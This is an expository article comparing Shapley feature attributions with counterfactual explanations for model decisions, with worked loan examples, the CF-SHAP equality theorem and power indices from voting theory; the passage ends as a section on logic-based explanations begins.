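# Shapley Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations: When They Agree and When They Diverge

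## How the two kinds of explanation work

Shapley feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are two ways of explaining a machine-learning model's output for a single input. A Shapley attribution divides the model's numerical output among the input features, assigning each a number. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. In the usual example, a lender could give a refused applicant a list of factors with a weight for each, or could tell them that it would have approved the loan if their income had been higher.

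Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to determine how players should share what they earn together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several earlier uses of the idea in machine learning together under the name SHAP. In the same year, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people subject to automated decisions, partly because they don't require explaining how the model works internally. Researchers then developed the two methods mostly separately. Whether both identify the same features for the same applicant depends on how they are defined.

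### The score and the decision

Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score f(x), where x is the list of an applicant's feature values, such as income, debts and recently opened accounts. The lender refuses every application whose score exceeds a threshold t, so the decision F(x) is 1 (refusal) if f(x) > t and 0 (approval) otherwise. With a threshold of 2, applicants who score 2.1 and 9 are both refused. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes strictly between the score f and the decision F, and much of what follows depends on which of them an explanation uses.

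### The Shapley value

A cooperative game is a rule v(S) that gives a value to every set S of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose there are two employees, Ana and Ben. Ana alone earns the company 10, Ben alone earns it 20, and together they earn 50. With nobody at work, the profit is zero. The difficulty is deciding how to divide credit for the extra 20 they earn only when both are at work.

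Shapley's solution credits each player with the increase in value when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 10 | 40 |
| Ben, then Ana | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

Each employee ends up with what they earn alone plus half of the joint surplus. For a set D of d players the general formula is

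$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is player i's marginal contribution to the set S. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. Ana can join either the empty company or Ben, each with weight one half, so her value is ½(10 − 0) + ½(50 − 20) = 20.

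Four properties make the formula attractive for dividing credit. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty one, which is 50 here. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them. The null-player property gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any set. Linearity means that if two games are added together, value by value, the players' shares are added too. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* combines efficiency and the null-player property into a single axiom and states that only Shapley's formula satisfies it together with symmetry and linearity. Anyone who accepts these properties must therefore accept the formula, and can disagree only about the choice of game.

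Computing Shapley values exactly is slow because the sum runs over every subset of the players, and thirty players already have more than a billion subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works for every game. Practical tools usually sample arrival orders or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

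### Features as players

To explain a model, SHAP makes the features the players and the score the payoff. The analogy with the company breaks at one point. An employee can stay at home, whereas most models need a value for every feature before they can compute anything. SHAP fills in the absent features from reference points, which are other inputs such as past applicants. With n reference points r⁽¹⁾ to r⁽ⁿ⁾, the game is

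$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\;r^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Features in S keep the applicant's values, all other features take the values of the reference point, and v(S) is the average score of the resulting inputs. This makes v(S) the average score of the reference set when S is empty and the applicant's own score when S contains every feature. Efficiency then means that the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the reference average.

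Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that these attributions are averages of the Shapley values from simpler games, each with one reference point. In a single-reference game, v(S) is the score of one mixed input. SHAP's game is the average of all such games, and because Shapley values are linear, its Shapley values are the average of theirs. One can therefore explain the applicant against each reference point separately and then average the results.

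One of their toy models recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is both male and a good lifter. The applicant here is both, so he scores 1. In the reference set, 10% of people are neither male nor good lifters, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well. When the applicant is compared with someone who has neither attribute, each feature gets half the credit. When he is compared with a man who lifts poorly, lifting gets all the credit. When he is compared with a man who lifts well, their scores are equal, so neither feature gets any. Averaged over the reference set, being male gets 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 and lifting gets 0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. These add up to 0.5, the applicant's score minus the reference average. The model's formula is symmetrical in the two features, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the reference set. This does not contradict the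 symmetry property, which concerns players who are interchangeable in the game, because the reference points are part of the game.

Changing the reference set therefore changes the comparison. Merrick and Taly also explained why a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan marketplace, gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for refusal. With all applicants as the reference set, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. With only applicants whom the model would accept, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts received the largest attribution both times, 0.10 and then 0.11. The comparison with accepted applicants is surely closer to what a refused borrower wants to know.

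Averaging over reference points can also hide a feature's influence. For a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found a mean attribution of 3 rentals to the hour of the day and 47 to temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in absolute terms in more than 60% of the single-reference games. It raised the prediction relative to some reference points and lowered it relative to others, so its attributions nearly cancelled in the average.

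A single fixed reference point avoids the cancelling but makes the result depend on one choice, which can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a feature for gender and a reference point of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1, his gender receives −10, although his score is the same. Using the average as the reference point removes this dependence on coding, but it compares him with a person who is half male and half female.

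How to fill in the absent values is a further choice. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP by drawing absent values from their distribution given the present ones, then approximated it by ignoring the dependence between features, as the formula above does. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a study should report its reference points along with its numbers.

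### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been offered one on £45,000. The explanation states a fact about the decision and one change that would have reversed it. In the notation above, a counterfactual for an input x is another input x′. It must be valid, meaning that F(x′) differs from F(x). It should be close to x under some measure of distance, since a different outcome for a very different applicant explains little. It should also be plausible, meaning that the input could occur, which rules out a 22-year-old with twenty years of employment. Finally, it should be sparse, changing few features.

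Researchers disagree about which of these properties are essential. Albini and colleagues include validity, closeness and plausibility in the definition and treat sparsity as a further aim. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists validity, similarity and sparsity as fundamental. It counts plausibility as a later extension, along with actionability, the requirement that the person can make the change. The priority given to each property matters because they conflict. For example, a counterfactual that raises an applicant's income but leaves their savings and tax payments unchanged is sparse, but it may not describe any real person.

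Researchers now measure each property of a counterfactual separately. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 14 methods for generating counterfactuals on 18 datasets. For classification tasks, it defines validity as the share of attempts that reach the desired class, closeness as a distance between the original and altered inputs, and sparsity as the fraction of features changed. It measures plausibility with a separate model trained to estimate how probable an input is among data of the target class.

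To find a counterfactual, a program searches the space of inputs around x. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the formula of Wachter and colleagues, which turns the search into a minimisation:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the candidate. The squared term grows as the candidate's score moves away from the target, and λ sets the weight of that term relative to distance. If λ is too small, the best candidate stays near the original and may not cross the threshold. Other methods don't use such a formula. One family tests points in a widening sphere around x until the decision flips, and Albini and colleagues used the input's nearest neighbours as its counterfactuals in their experiments.

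A refused applicant usually has many counterfactuals. Income could rise, debt could fall, or both could change a little. Wherever the score varies smoothly, the inputs exactly at the threshold form a line or a surface, and every point on it is a candidate. Which candidate is closest depends on the measure of distance. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some methods minimise the set of changed features, while others accept more changes as long as the total shift stays small. Wachter and colleagues saw the range of candidates as an advantage and suggested giving people several diverse counterfactuals, since the smallest change may involve something a particular person cannot alter.

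### One applicant, explained both ways

A two-feature model shows how far the two explanations can diverge. Suppose a lender calculates a risk score of 4a + b and refuses applicants who score above 2. Here a measures how heavily applicants use their existing credit, and b measures how many accounts they have recently opened. Both are on comparable scales with the average applicant at zero, so negative values are possible. One applicant has a = 0 and b = 5, so their score is 5 and the lender refuses them. The reference point is the average applicant, (0, 0), whose score is 0.

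With no features present, the score is 0. With only a present, it is still 0 because the applicant's a equals the reference value. It is 5 with only b present and 5 with both. Whichever feature is added first, a adds 0 and b adds 5, so the Shapley values are (0, 5). For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut multiplies each feature's weight by its distance from the reference average. This gives the same values, 4 × (0 − 0) = 0 for a and 1 × (5 − 0) = 5 for b. The Shapley explanation therefore attributes the refusal entirely to recently opened accounts.

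A counterfactual has to lower the score by 3, from 5 to 2. Each unit of a adds four points to the score, and each unit of b adds one. Reaching 2 therefore requires lowering a by 0.75 if only a changes, or b by 3 if only b changes. If size is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change lowers only a, even though a has an attribution of zero and b has all of the attribution.

Both calculations are correct. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the reference, so a feature at the reference value gets zero however large its weight. If the weight of a were 400 instead of 4, its attribution would still be zero, but the change needed to overturn the refusal would shrink to less than a hundredth of a unit. The counterfactual looks for the smallest change that would flip the decision. It depends on the weights, the gap between the score and the threshold,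 and how heavily changes to each feature are penalized, but not on the reference point. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations address a different question from the attribution of a single output.

The attributions depend on the reference point, and the counterfactual depends on how hard each feature is to change. Using the counterfactual itself, (−0.75, 5), as the reference point would change the attributions to (3, 0). Albini and colleagues develop this approach under the name CF-SHAP. If a unit of a were more than four times as hard to change as a unit of b, opening fewer accounts would be the easiest way to get a loan, and both explanations would identify the same feature.

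The choice of distance measure affects the counterfactual even when a unit change in either feature counts equally. Under straight-line distance, the nearest point at the threshold lowers a by about 0.71 and b by about 0.18. Summing the absolute changes instead concentrates the change on one feature. *ACE* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind to keep its counterfactuals sparse.

### Score against decision, and two further differences

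Albini and colleagues trace the gap between SHAP and counterfactuals to three formal differences, all of which appear in the loan example. One is that SHAP works on the score, while the validity of a counterfactual depends on the decision. If the lender raised the threshold from 2 to 4, the attributions would remain (0, 5), but the necessary change in a would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. At a threshold of 6, the lender would approve the applicant, and the attributions would still be (0, 5). The distinction is less clear in practice because the search formula of Wachter and colleagues uses the score to move towards the target, but only the decision determines whether a candidate is valid.

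Shapley values must also add up to a fixed total, the applicant's score minus the reference average, but counterfactuals have no such constraint. If each changed feature counts as one point, the total is 1 for the counterfactual that changes only a and 2 for the straight-line solution, although both take the score from 5 to 2.

The last difference is in how finely each method distinguishes between features. SHAP gives every feature a graded number, even with a single reference point, while a counterfactual sorts features only by whether they change. In the straight-line solution, both features change and so count alike, yet feature a accounts for about 2.82 of the 3-point fall in the score and feature b for only 0.18. A counterfactual does state the new values, so a reader can see how far each feature has moved, but those distances are a poor guide to effect on the score, since a move of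 0.75 in a has the same effect as a move of 3 in b.

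## The theorem that makes the two explanations equal

In 2023 Albini and colleagues proved that Shapley values and counterfactuals can produce identical feature scores if both methods are modified. For the Shapley values, they used counterfactuals as the reference points and replaced the model's score with its decision. For the counterfactuals, they counted how often each feature changes in a set of counterfactuals and rescaled the counts to add up to 1. The two sets of numbers are the same whenever every counterfactual is minimal, which means that no smaller part of its changes would flip the decision. Each step removes a difference between the methods, and most steps also discard some information.

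### Counterfactuals as reference points

The Shapley side begins with CF-SHAP, which *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) defines as SHAP with counterfactuals of the explained input as the reference set. The reference set therefore varies from one applicant to the next. A fixed set, such as all past applicants, may contain people very unlike the person asking. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have held their accounts for years.

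In the earlier loan example, the score is 4a + b and the lender refuses scores above 2. When the counterfactual (−0.75, 5) is the only reference point, the applicant (0, 5) gets attributions of (3, 0) instead of (0, 5). Changing a from −0.75 back to 0 raises the score from 2 to 5, and b contributes nothing because it is 5 in both inputs.

The attribution now picks out the same feature as the counterfactual, but this follows from the choice of reference point. A lender who instead used the counterfactual (0, 2), which lowers only b, would get the attribution (0, 3). A lender who used both counterfactuals would get the average of the two attributions, (1.5, 1.5).

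The total of 3 is also how far the applicant's score exceeds the threshold. Albini and colleagues point out that the total and this gap are equal whenever the score varies continuously and the counterfactuals lie exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval. Scores from tree-based models change in jumps, so a counterfactual may land well below the threshold, and the total then overstates the gap. In their 2021 experiments, they moved each counterfactual in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the boundary, which brought the average score very close to the threshold.

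The applicant can't tell from an attribution of 3 whether to raise or lower a. CF-SHAP therefore adds a sign for each feature: −1 if the feature's average value among the counterfactuals is lower than the applicant's, +1 if it is higher and 0 if they are equal. Here the signs are −1 for a and 0 for b.

CF-SHAP also loses part of the linearity property. Shapley values are still linear for any fixed reference set, but one model's counterfactuals may not be counterfactuals for another. If a lender adds the scores of two models, the CF-SHAP values of the combined model will generally differ from the sum of the two models' values, because the reference set changes with the model.

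### Replacing the score by the decision

CF-SHAP still divides up the score. To bring it closer to counterfactuals, Albini and colleagues put the decision F in its place. If x′⁽¹⁾ to x′⁽ⁿ⁾ are counterfactuals for the applicant x, the game is

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F\bigl(x_S,\;x'^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The value of a set S is now the share of counterfactuals for which restoring the features in S to the applicant's values brings the refusal back. It is 0 for the empty set, since the lender approves every counterfactual, and 1 for the full set, since restoring every feature gives the refused applicant. By efficiency, the attributions add up to 1. Albini and colleagues call these attributions binary CF-SHAP values.

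For the counterfactual (−0.75, 5), CF-SHAP gives (3, 0) and binary CF-SHAP gives (1, 0), which differ only in scale. The difference is larger for the nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance, which lowers a by about 0.71 and b by about 0.18. There, CF-SHAP gives about (2.82, 0.18) and binary CF-SHAP gives (½, ½). Restoring a alone raises the score from 2 to 4.82, and restoring b alone raises it to 2.18. The lender refuses both inputs, so the two features get equal credit in the decision game.

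Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han computed Shapley values for a decision in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), before Albini and colleagues described the use of the decision as new to feature attribution. The 2020 paper credits Moeyersoms and colleagues (2016) with a way of turning decisions that have more than two outcomes into a 0-or-1 score for this purpose. In one of its examples, the feature with the largest share of the score, 10 out of 22, gets a Shapley value of zero when the game uses the decision instead of the score, because the feature adds to the score only when another feature has already brought the score to the threshold.

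### Counting changes

The counterfactual side starts from change frequency, the share of counterfactuals in which a feature differs from its original value. Albini and colleagues attribute this score to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). For feature i it is

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[x'^{(j)}_i\neq x_i\bigr]$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The underlying assumption is that features which change more often matter more.

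Change frequencies add up to the average number of features changed per counterfactual, which is usually more than 1. To match the efficiency property, Albini and colleagues divide each indicator by the number of features that the counterfactual changes, written c⁽ʲ⁾:

$$\hat\psi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb{1}\bigl[x'^{(j)}_i\neq x_i\bigr]}{c^{(j)}}$$

Every counterfactual now contributes one point, shared equally among the features it changes. Suppose the set contains (−0.75, 5), which changes only a, and the straight-line counterfactual, which changes both features. The change frequencies are 1 for a and ½ for b, and the normalised frequencies are ¾ and ¼. Dividing the raw frequencies by their total of 1.5, rather than dividing within each counterfactual, would give ⅔ and ⅓.

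### The theorem and its proof

If every counterfactual in a set is minimal, the binary CF-SHAP values computed from that set equal the normalised change frequencies. The theorem holds for any type of model, any measure of distance and any program used to find the counterfactuals.

The definition of a minimal counterfactual needs some care. Let C be the set of features that a counterfactual x′ changes. It is minimal if restoring any non-empty part of C to the applicant's values brings the refusal back:

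$$F\bigl(x_S,\;x'_{\bar S}\bigr)=1\quad\text{for every non-empty } S\subseteq C$$

A minimal counterfactual doesn't have to change the fewest features possible. If an applicant could win approval by changing income alone or by changing debt and savings together, both counterfactuals are minimal, as long as changing only debt or only savings wouldn't be enough. The definition also doesn't limit the size of the changes. Lowering a by 2 when 0.75 would be enough is still minimal, because it changes only one feature.

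Every counterfactual contains a minimal one, which a program can find by restoring features to their original values until no smaller set of changes works. Albini and colleagues restore one feature at a time and abandon a branch of the search when the model refuses again. This can miss a smaller counterfactual if an extra change can turn an approval back into a refusal. Suppose changing three features leads to approval, and so does changing only the first, but changing the first and just one of the others does not. The search stops at both pairs and never tries the first feature alone. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who call minimal sets irreducible, check every subset of a successful candidate, which is slower but finds the smaller counterfactual.

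The binary CF-SHAP values for a set of counterfactuals are the average of the values for each counterfactual alone, by the decomposition that Merrick and Taly proved. Normalised frequencies are also averages over the set, by definition, so we only need to show that the two agree for one minimal counterfactual with c changed features.

Because the counterfactual is minimal, v(S) is determined for every S. If S contains none of the changed features, the mixed input is the counterfactual, so v(S) = 0. If S contains at least one, the outcome is again a refusal, so v(S) = 1. Three properties of the Shapley value then determine the attributions.

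1. An unchanged feature has the same value in both inputs, so adding it to a set never alters the decision. By the null-player property it gets 0.
2. Take any two changed features and any set that contains neither. Adding one of them produces the same value as adding the other, namely 1. By symmetry they get equal shares.
3. The shares add up to v(D) − v(∅) = 1 − 0 = 1, where D is the set of all features. By efficiency each of the c changed features gets 1/c.

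The normalised frequency for this counterfactual is also 1/c for each changed feature and 0 for the rest, which completes the proof. Averaging over the orders in which features can join gives the same Shapley values. In any order, the first changed feature to join restores the refusal and receives the full credit. Each changed feature is first among the changed features in 1/c of the orders.

The published proof contains a slip in the symmetry step. It gives a set S the value 1 only if S contains all the changed features, which would be right if S listed the features that take their new values. In the game as defined, S lists the features that keep the applicant's values, and it has value 1 if it contains at least one changed feature. The theorem still holds because the changed features are interchangeable under either reading of S.

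### A weaker condition

Minimality is sufficient for equality but not necessary. In the loan example, the counterfactual (−0.75, 2) makes both single-feature changes at once. Either change alone would have reversed the refusal, so the counterfactual isn't minimal. Yet the two features are interchangeable here too, because the refusal returns only when both go back to their original values. Binary CF-SHAP and normalised change frequency both give (½, ½).

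For a single counterfactual, Albini and colleagues identify a condition, equal maximal sparsity, that holds exactly when the two explanations are equal. Normalised frequency gives all changed features the same share, and binary CF-SHAP gives unchanged features nothing and adds up to 1. The two are therefore equal if and only if all changed features have the same Shapley value. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that their condition amounts to this requirement. Checking it generally requires computing the Shapley values, whereas checking minimality requires only queries to the model.

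Counterfactuals with equal shares can also differ in how many of their changes are necessary. The straight-line counterfactual and (−0.75, 2) both have the attribution (½, ½), but the first needs both of its changes and the second needs only one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same ambiguity in two decision rules that each give both features ½, although one rule requires both features together and the other requires only one of them.

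If every counterfactual in a set satisfies the condition, the two methods' averages over the set are equal. The averages can also be equal when some counterfactuals don't satisfy it, because errors can cancel. For example, the counterfactuals (−0.75, 4) and (−0.25, 2) each change both features. In the first, only the change in a affects the decision, so binary CF-SHAP gives (1, 0). In the second, only the change in b does, so it gives (0, 1). Normalised frequency wrongly gives (½, ½) for each, but both methods average to (½, ½) over the pair.

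Removing unused changes isn't enough either. Albini and colleagues show that equal maximal sparsity rules out such changes, but their example has no unused changes and still lacks equal maximal sparsity.

### A worked example with five features

The example has five yes-or-no features and the decision rule

$$F=x_1\wedge\bigl(x_2\vee(x_3\wedge x_4)\bigr)$$

F is 1 if x₁ is 1 and either x₂ is 1 or x₃ and x₄ are both 1. F does not depend on x₅. The input to explain has all five features at 1, and the single reference point has all five at 0.

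Since x₅ never affects the decision, the Shapley values depend only on the 24 orders in which the other four features can join. x₁ turns the decision to 1 in 14 of them, all except those where it comes first or where x₃ or x₄ alone precedes it. x₂ does so in 6 orders, and x₃ and x₄ in 2 each. Dividing by 24 gives Shapley values of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0 for x₁ to x₅. Normalised frequency gives 1/5 to every feature, including x₅, because the reference point changes them all. Without the change to x₅, it would give 1/4 to each of the other four, and the methods would still disagree even though every remaining change can affect the decision.

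Changing x₁ alone flips the decision, so the reference point isn't minimal. If x₁ stays at 1, the decision flips only if x₂ changes together with x₃ or x₄. The minimal counterfactuals therefore change {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}. With these three as the reference set, x₁ gets a full point from the first and nothing from the others, which averages to ⅓. x₂ gets half a point from each of the other two, which also averages to ⅓. x₃ and x₄ each get half a point from one counterfactual, which averages to ⅙.

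| Reference set | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features at 0 | Binary CF-SHAP | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| All features at 0 | Normalised frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Three minimal counterfactuals | Binary CF-SHAP | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Three minimal counterfactuals | Normalised frequency | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Three minimal counterfactuals | Raw frequency | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

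Both methods had to be changed before they agreed. The Shapley value of x₁ fell from 7/12 to ⅓, and that of x₂ rose from ¼ to ⅓, so a clear ranking became a tie. Raw change frequency ranks x₂ first because it appears in two of the three counterfactuals, although changing x₂ alone can never flip the decision. A different measure in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, called necessity, is how often changing one feature alone yields a valid counterfactual. For this input, necessity would be 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other feature.

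Albini and colleagues list the minimal sets of changes as {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}, but under the formula they print, changing x₁ alone is enough to change the decision. The sets they list are the minimal sufficient sets, the smallest groups of features that keep the decision at 1 when held at their original values. If the references are counterfactuals that change these sets, the theorem doesn't apply and the two methods disagree. Binary CF-SHAP gives x₁ all the attribution, because returning x₁ to its original value restores the original decision in both cases, while normalised frequency gives the five features 5/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 0, in order.

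Swapping "and" with "or" throughout the printed formula would correct the list without changing the Shapley values of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, so this is probably an error of presentation. The listed sets are also useful for calculating those values. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the Harsanyi dividends of the sets that contain it. A set's dividend is the part of its value that its smaller subsets don't already account for. The sets {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄} each have a dividend of 1. The set of all four features has a value of 1, but these two subsets already account for 2, so its dividend is −1. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore ½ + ⅓ − ¼ = 7/12. Albini and colleagues built their formula for equal maximal sparsity from sums of this kind.

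### Other power indices

Once the game uses the decision, a single counterfactual gives every set of features a value of 0 or 1. Voting theory studies games of this form, in which a coalition of voters either can or can't pass a motion. The Shapley value of such a game is the Shapley–Shubik power index, which measures a voter's influence as the share of arrival orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

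Albini and colleagues extend the theorem to every index that, when c voters must all agree, gives each of them 1/c and everyone else nothing. They name three such indices. A voter's Banzhaf index is the share of combinations of the other voters in which that voter decides the outcome. The Deegan–Packel index considers only minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves, and divides one point equally among the members of each. The Holler–Packel index depends on how many minimal winning coalitions a voter belongs to.

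The extension depends on how these indices are scaled. If three voters must all agree, each is decisive only when the other two both vote yes. That is one of the four ways the other two can vote, so each voter's raw Banzhaf value is ¼ rather than the required ⅓.

| Index, three necessary voters | Each voter | Total | Each voter after dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
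| Banzhaf, raw | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Deegan–Packel, averaged over coalitions | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Holler–Packel, raw count | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The numbers are the same if any one of the three voters can pass the motion alone, which is the form the decision game takes for a minimal counterfactual. The theorem therefore covers the Banzhaf and Holler–Packel indices only after they are normalised within each counterfactual. For counterfactuals that change one or two features, the raw Banzhaf values already sum to 1, with each feature getting 1 or ½ respectively. With five changes they would sum to only 5/16, so longer counterfactuals would count for less in the average.

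*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) divides the Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of features. With three features, all necessary, each gets 1/12 under the first index and 1/4 under the second. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses the raw Holler–Packel count, but applies it to minimal sufficient sets. This reverses the ranking of x₁ and x₂ in the five-feature example, because x₁ belongs to both minimal sufficient sets and x₂ to one, while x₂ belongs to two of the minimal sets of changes and x₁ to one.

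Normalising has its own drawback. Working with minimal sets of changes, Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can have a fixed total of 1 and also satisfy symmetry, zero importance for features in no minimal set, and minimal monotonicity. Minimal monotonicity requires that a feature's importance not fall when the feature joins additional minimal sets, and that it stay the same when the sets containing the feature stay the same.

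An example with three features shows why. If the only minimal set is {1, 2}, features 1 and 2 must each get an importance of ½. If the only minimal set is {3}, feature 3 must get 1. If both sets are minimal in the same game, each feature belongs to the same minimal sets as before, so its importance can't change, and the total is 2.

Biradar and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a refused loan. The applicant is 22, wants to buy property, has a credit score of 0 and has 50,000 in the bank. Changing any of four minimal pairs of features would lead to approval: age and purpose, age and credit score, age and bank balance, or credit score and bank balance. Age makes up three of the eight entries in these pairs, so its normalised change frequency is 3/8. Biradar and colleagues then remove two of the lender's acceptance rules, which leaves only the first two pairs. Age now appears in two pairs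 instead of three, but its normalised frequency rises to 1/2 because bank balance no longer counts towards the total. Their Holler–Packel values, which need not sum to a fixed total across features, fall for age from 0.375 to 0.25.

For the same applicant, Biradar and colleagues also compute the Shapley–Shubik index for the whole game, in which a set of features wins if some change to it would secure approval. The index gives age 5/12 and purpose 1/12. Binary CF-SHAP, averaged over four counterfactuals that each make one of the four pairs of changes, gives them 3/8 and 1/8 instead. These are the Deegan–Packel values for the whole game, scaled to add up to 1. Binary CF-SHAP matches these scaled values whenever the reference set represents every minimal set of changes exactly once. In that case, normalised change frequency divides one point equally among the features in each minimal set and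 averages the results, which is the Deegan–Packel rule, and by the theorem binary CF-SHAP does the same.

Some researchers would welcome that outcome. Datta and colleagues, early advocates of Shapley values for explaining models, suggested in an appendix that the Deegan–Packel index might be better suited to linking explanation with causality, as Biradar and colleagues recall. Biradar and colleagues criticise the index's raw form for depending too heavily on the number of minimal sets, since a feature that can change the outcome alone may score lower than one that belongs to three minimal pairs. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), which treats such indices as general measures of feature importance, reports difficulty constructing simple cases where Deegan–Packel gives clearly bad results, but notes that the index lacks several desirable properties.

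### The price of equality

For a minimal counterfactual, the Shapley value gives each of the c changed features the same score, 1/c, so any difference between changed features in the final scores comes from averaging over different counterfactuals. In the five-feature example, a reference set containing only the counterfactual that changes x₂ and x₄ would give each of them ½ and x₁ zero, although changing x₁ alone could flip the decision. If nine out of ten counterfactuals changed only x₁, its score would be at least 0.9. The theorem holds for all of these sets and gives no reason to prefer one. A program that starts from similar past applicants and reduces each to a minimal counterfactual may produce the same set of changes many times, and the scores then partly reflect which past applicants happened to be similar.

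Equal shares within a counterfactual are reasonable for showing which changes were needed to alter the decision, but misleading if a reader takes them to mean that the changes had similar effects on the score. In the straight-line solution to the loan problem, nearly all of the fall in the risk score comes from a, but the lender would still refuse without the small change in b.

Minimality also makes the Shapley calculation redundant. When the reference point had all features at 0, the Shapley value was useful because it gave no credit to the unused x₅ and most of the credit to x₁. With minimal counterfactuals, the search has already removed the unused changes, so a simple count gives the same answer as the Shapley formula. The theorem is most useful as a warning about counting changes in counterfactuals that aren't minimal. In the 2023 experiments, imposing minimality changed the feature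 rankings much more than normalising the frequencies did.

The warning applies particularly to counterfactuals drawn from real data. Another applicant who received a loan will usually differ from the refused one in many ways, including in features the model does not use. Albini and colleagues raised this objection to change frequency in 2021, arguing that a feature may change often only because it is correlated with one the model uses. They thought such a score could still be useful in medicine, but not to a borrower who wants to know why the model's output led to a refusal.

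However, removing those correlated changes brings back the conflict between changing few features and describing a plausible applicant. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the same conflict within Shapley methods. It compares a version that ignores dependence between features with one that accounts for it and so spreads credit to correlated features that the model may not use. In a test on a loan-default model, applicants replaced their features with average values, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the ranking came from the version that ignores dependence. Albini and colleagues prefer that version and accept less plausible counterfactuals to get scores that reflect only what the model uses.

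## What logic shows about sufficient sets and minimal counterfactuals

The equality theorem takes a set of counterfactuals as given, so the scores depend on which ones a program found. Researchers in logic-based explanation remove that dependence by considering every possible input, but they ignore how large or plausible a change is.

### Definitions over the whole input space

For an input x, a set S of features is sufficient if

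$$F(y)=F(x)\quad\text{for every input } y \text{ with } y_S=x_S$$

A set S of features is sufficient for the model's decision on an input x if holding S at its values in x keeps the decision, whatever values the other features take. S is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A set C of features is a minimal change if changing only features in C can alter the decision, and no smaller part of C can do this. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations, because they explain why the model made its decision, and minimal changes contrastive explanations, because they explain why it didn't make a different one.

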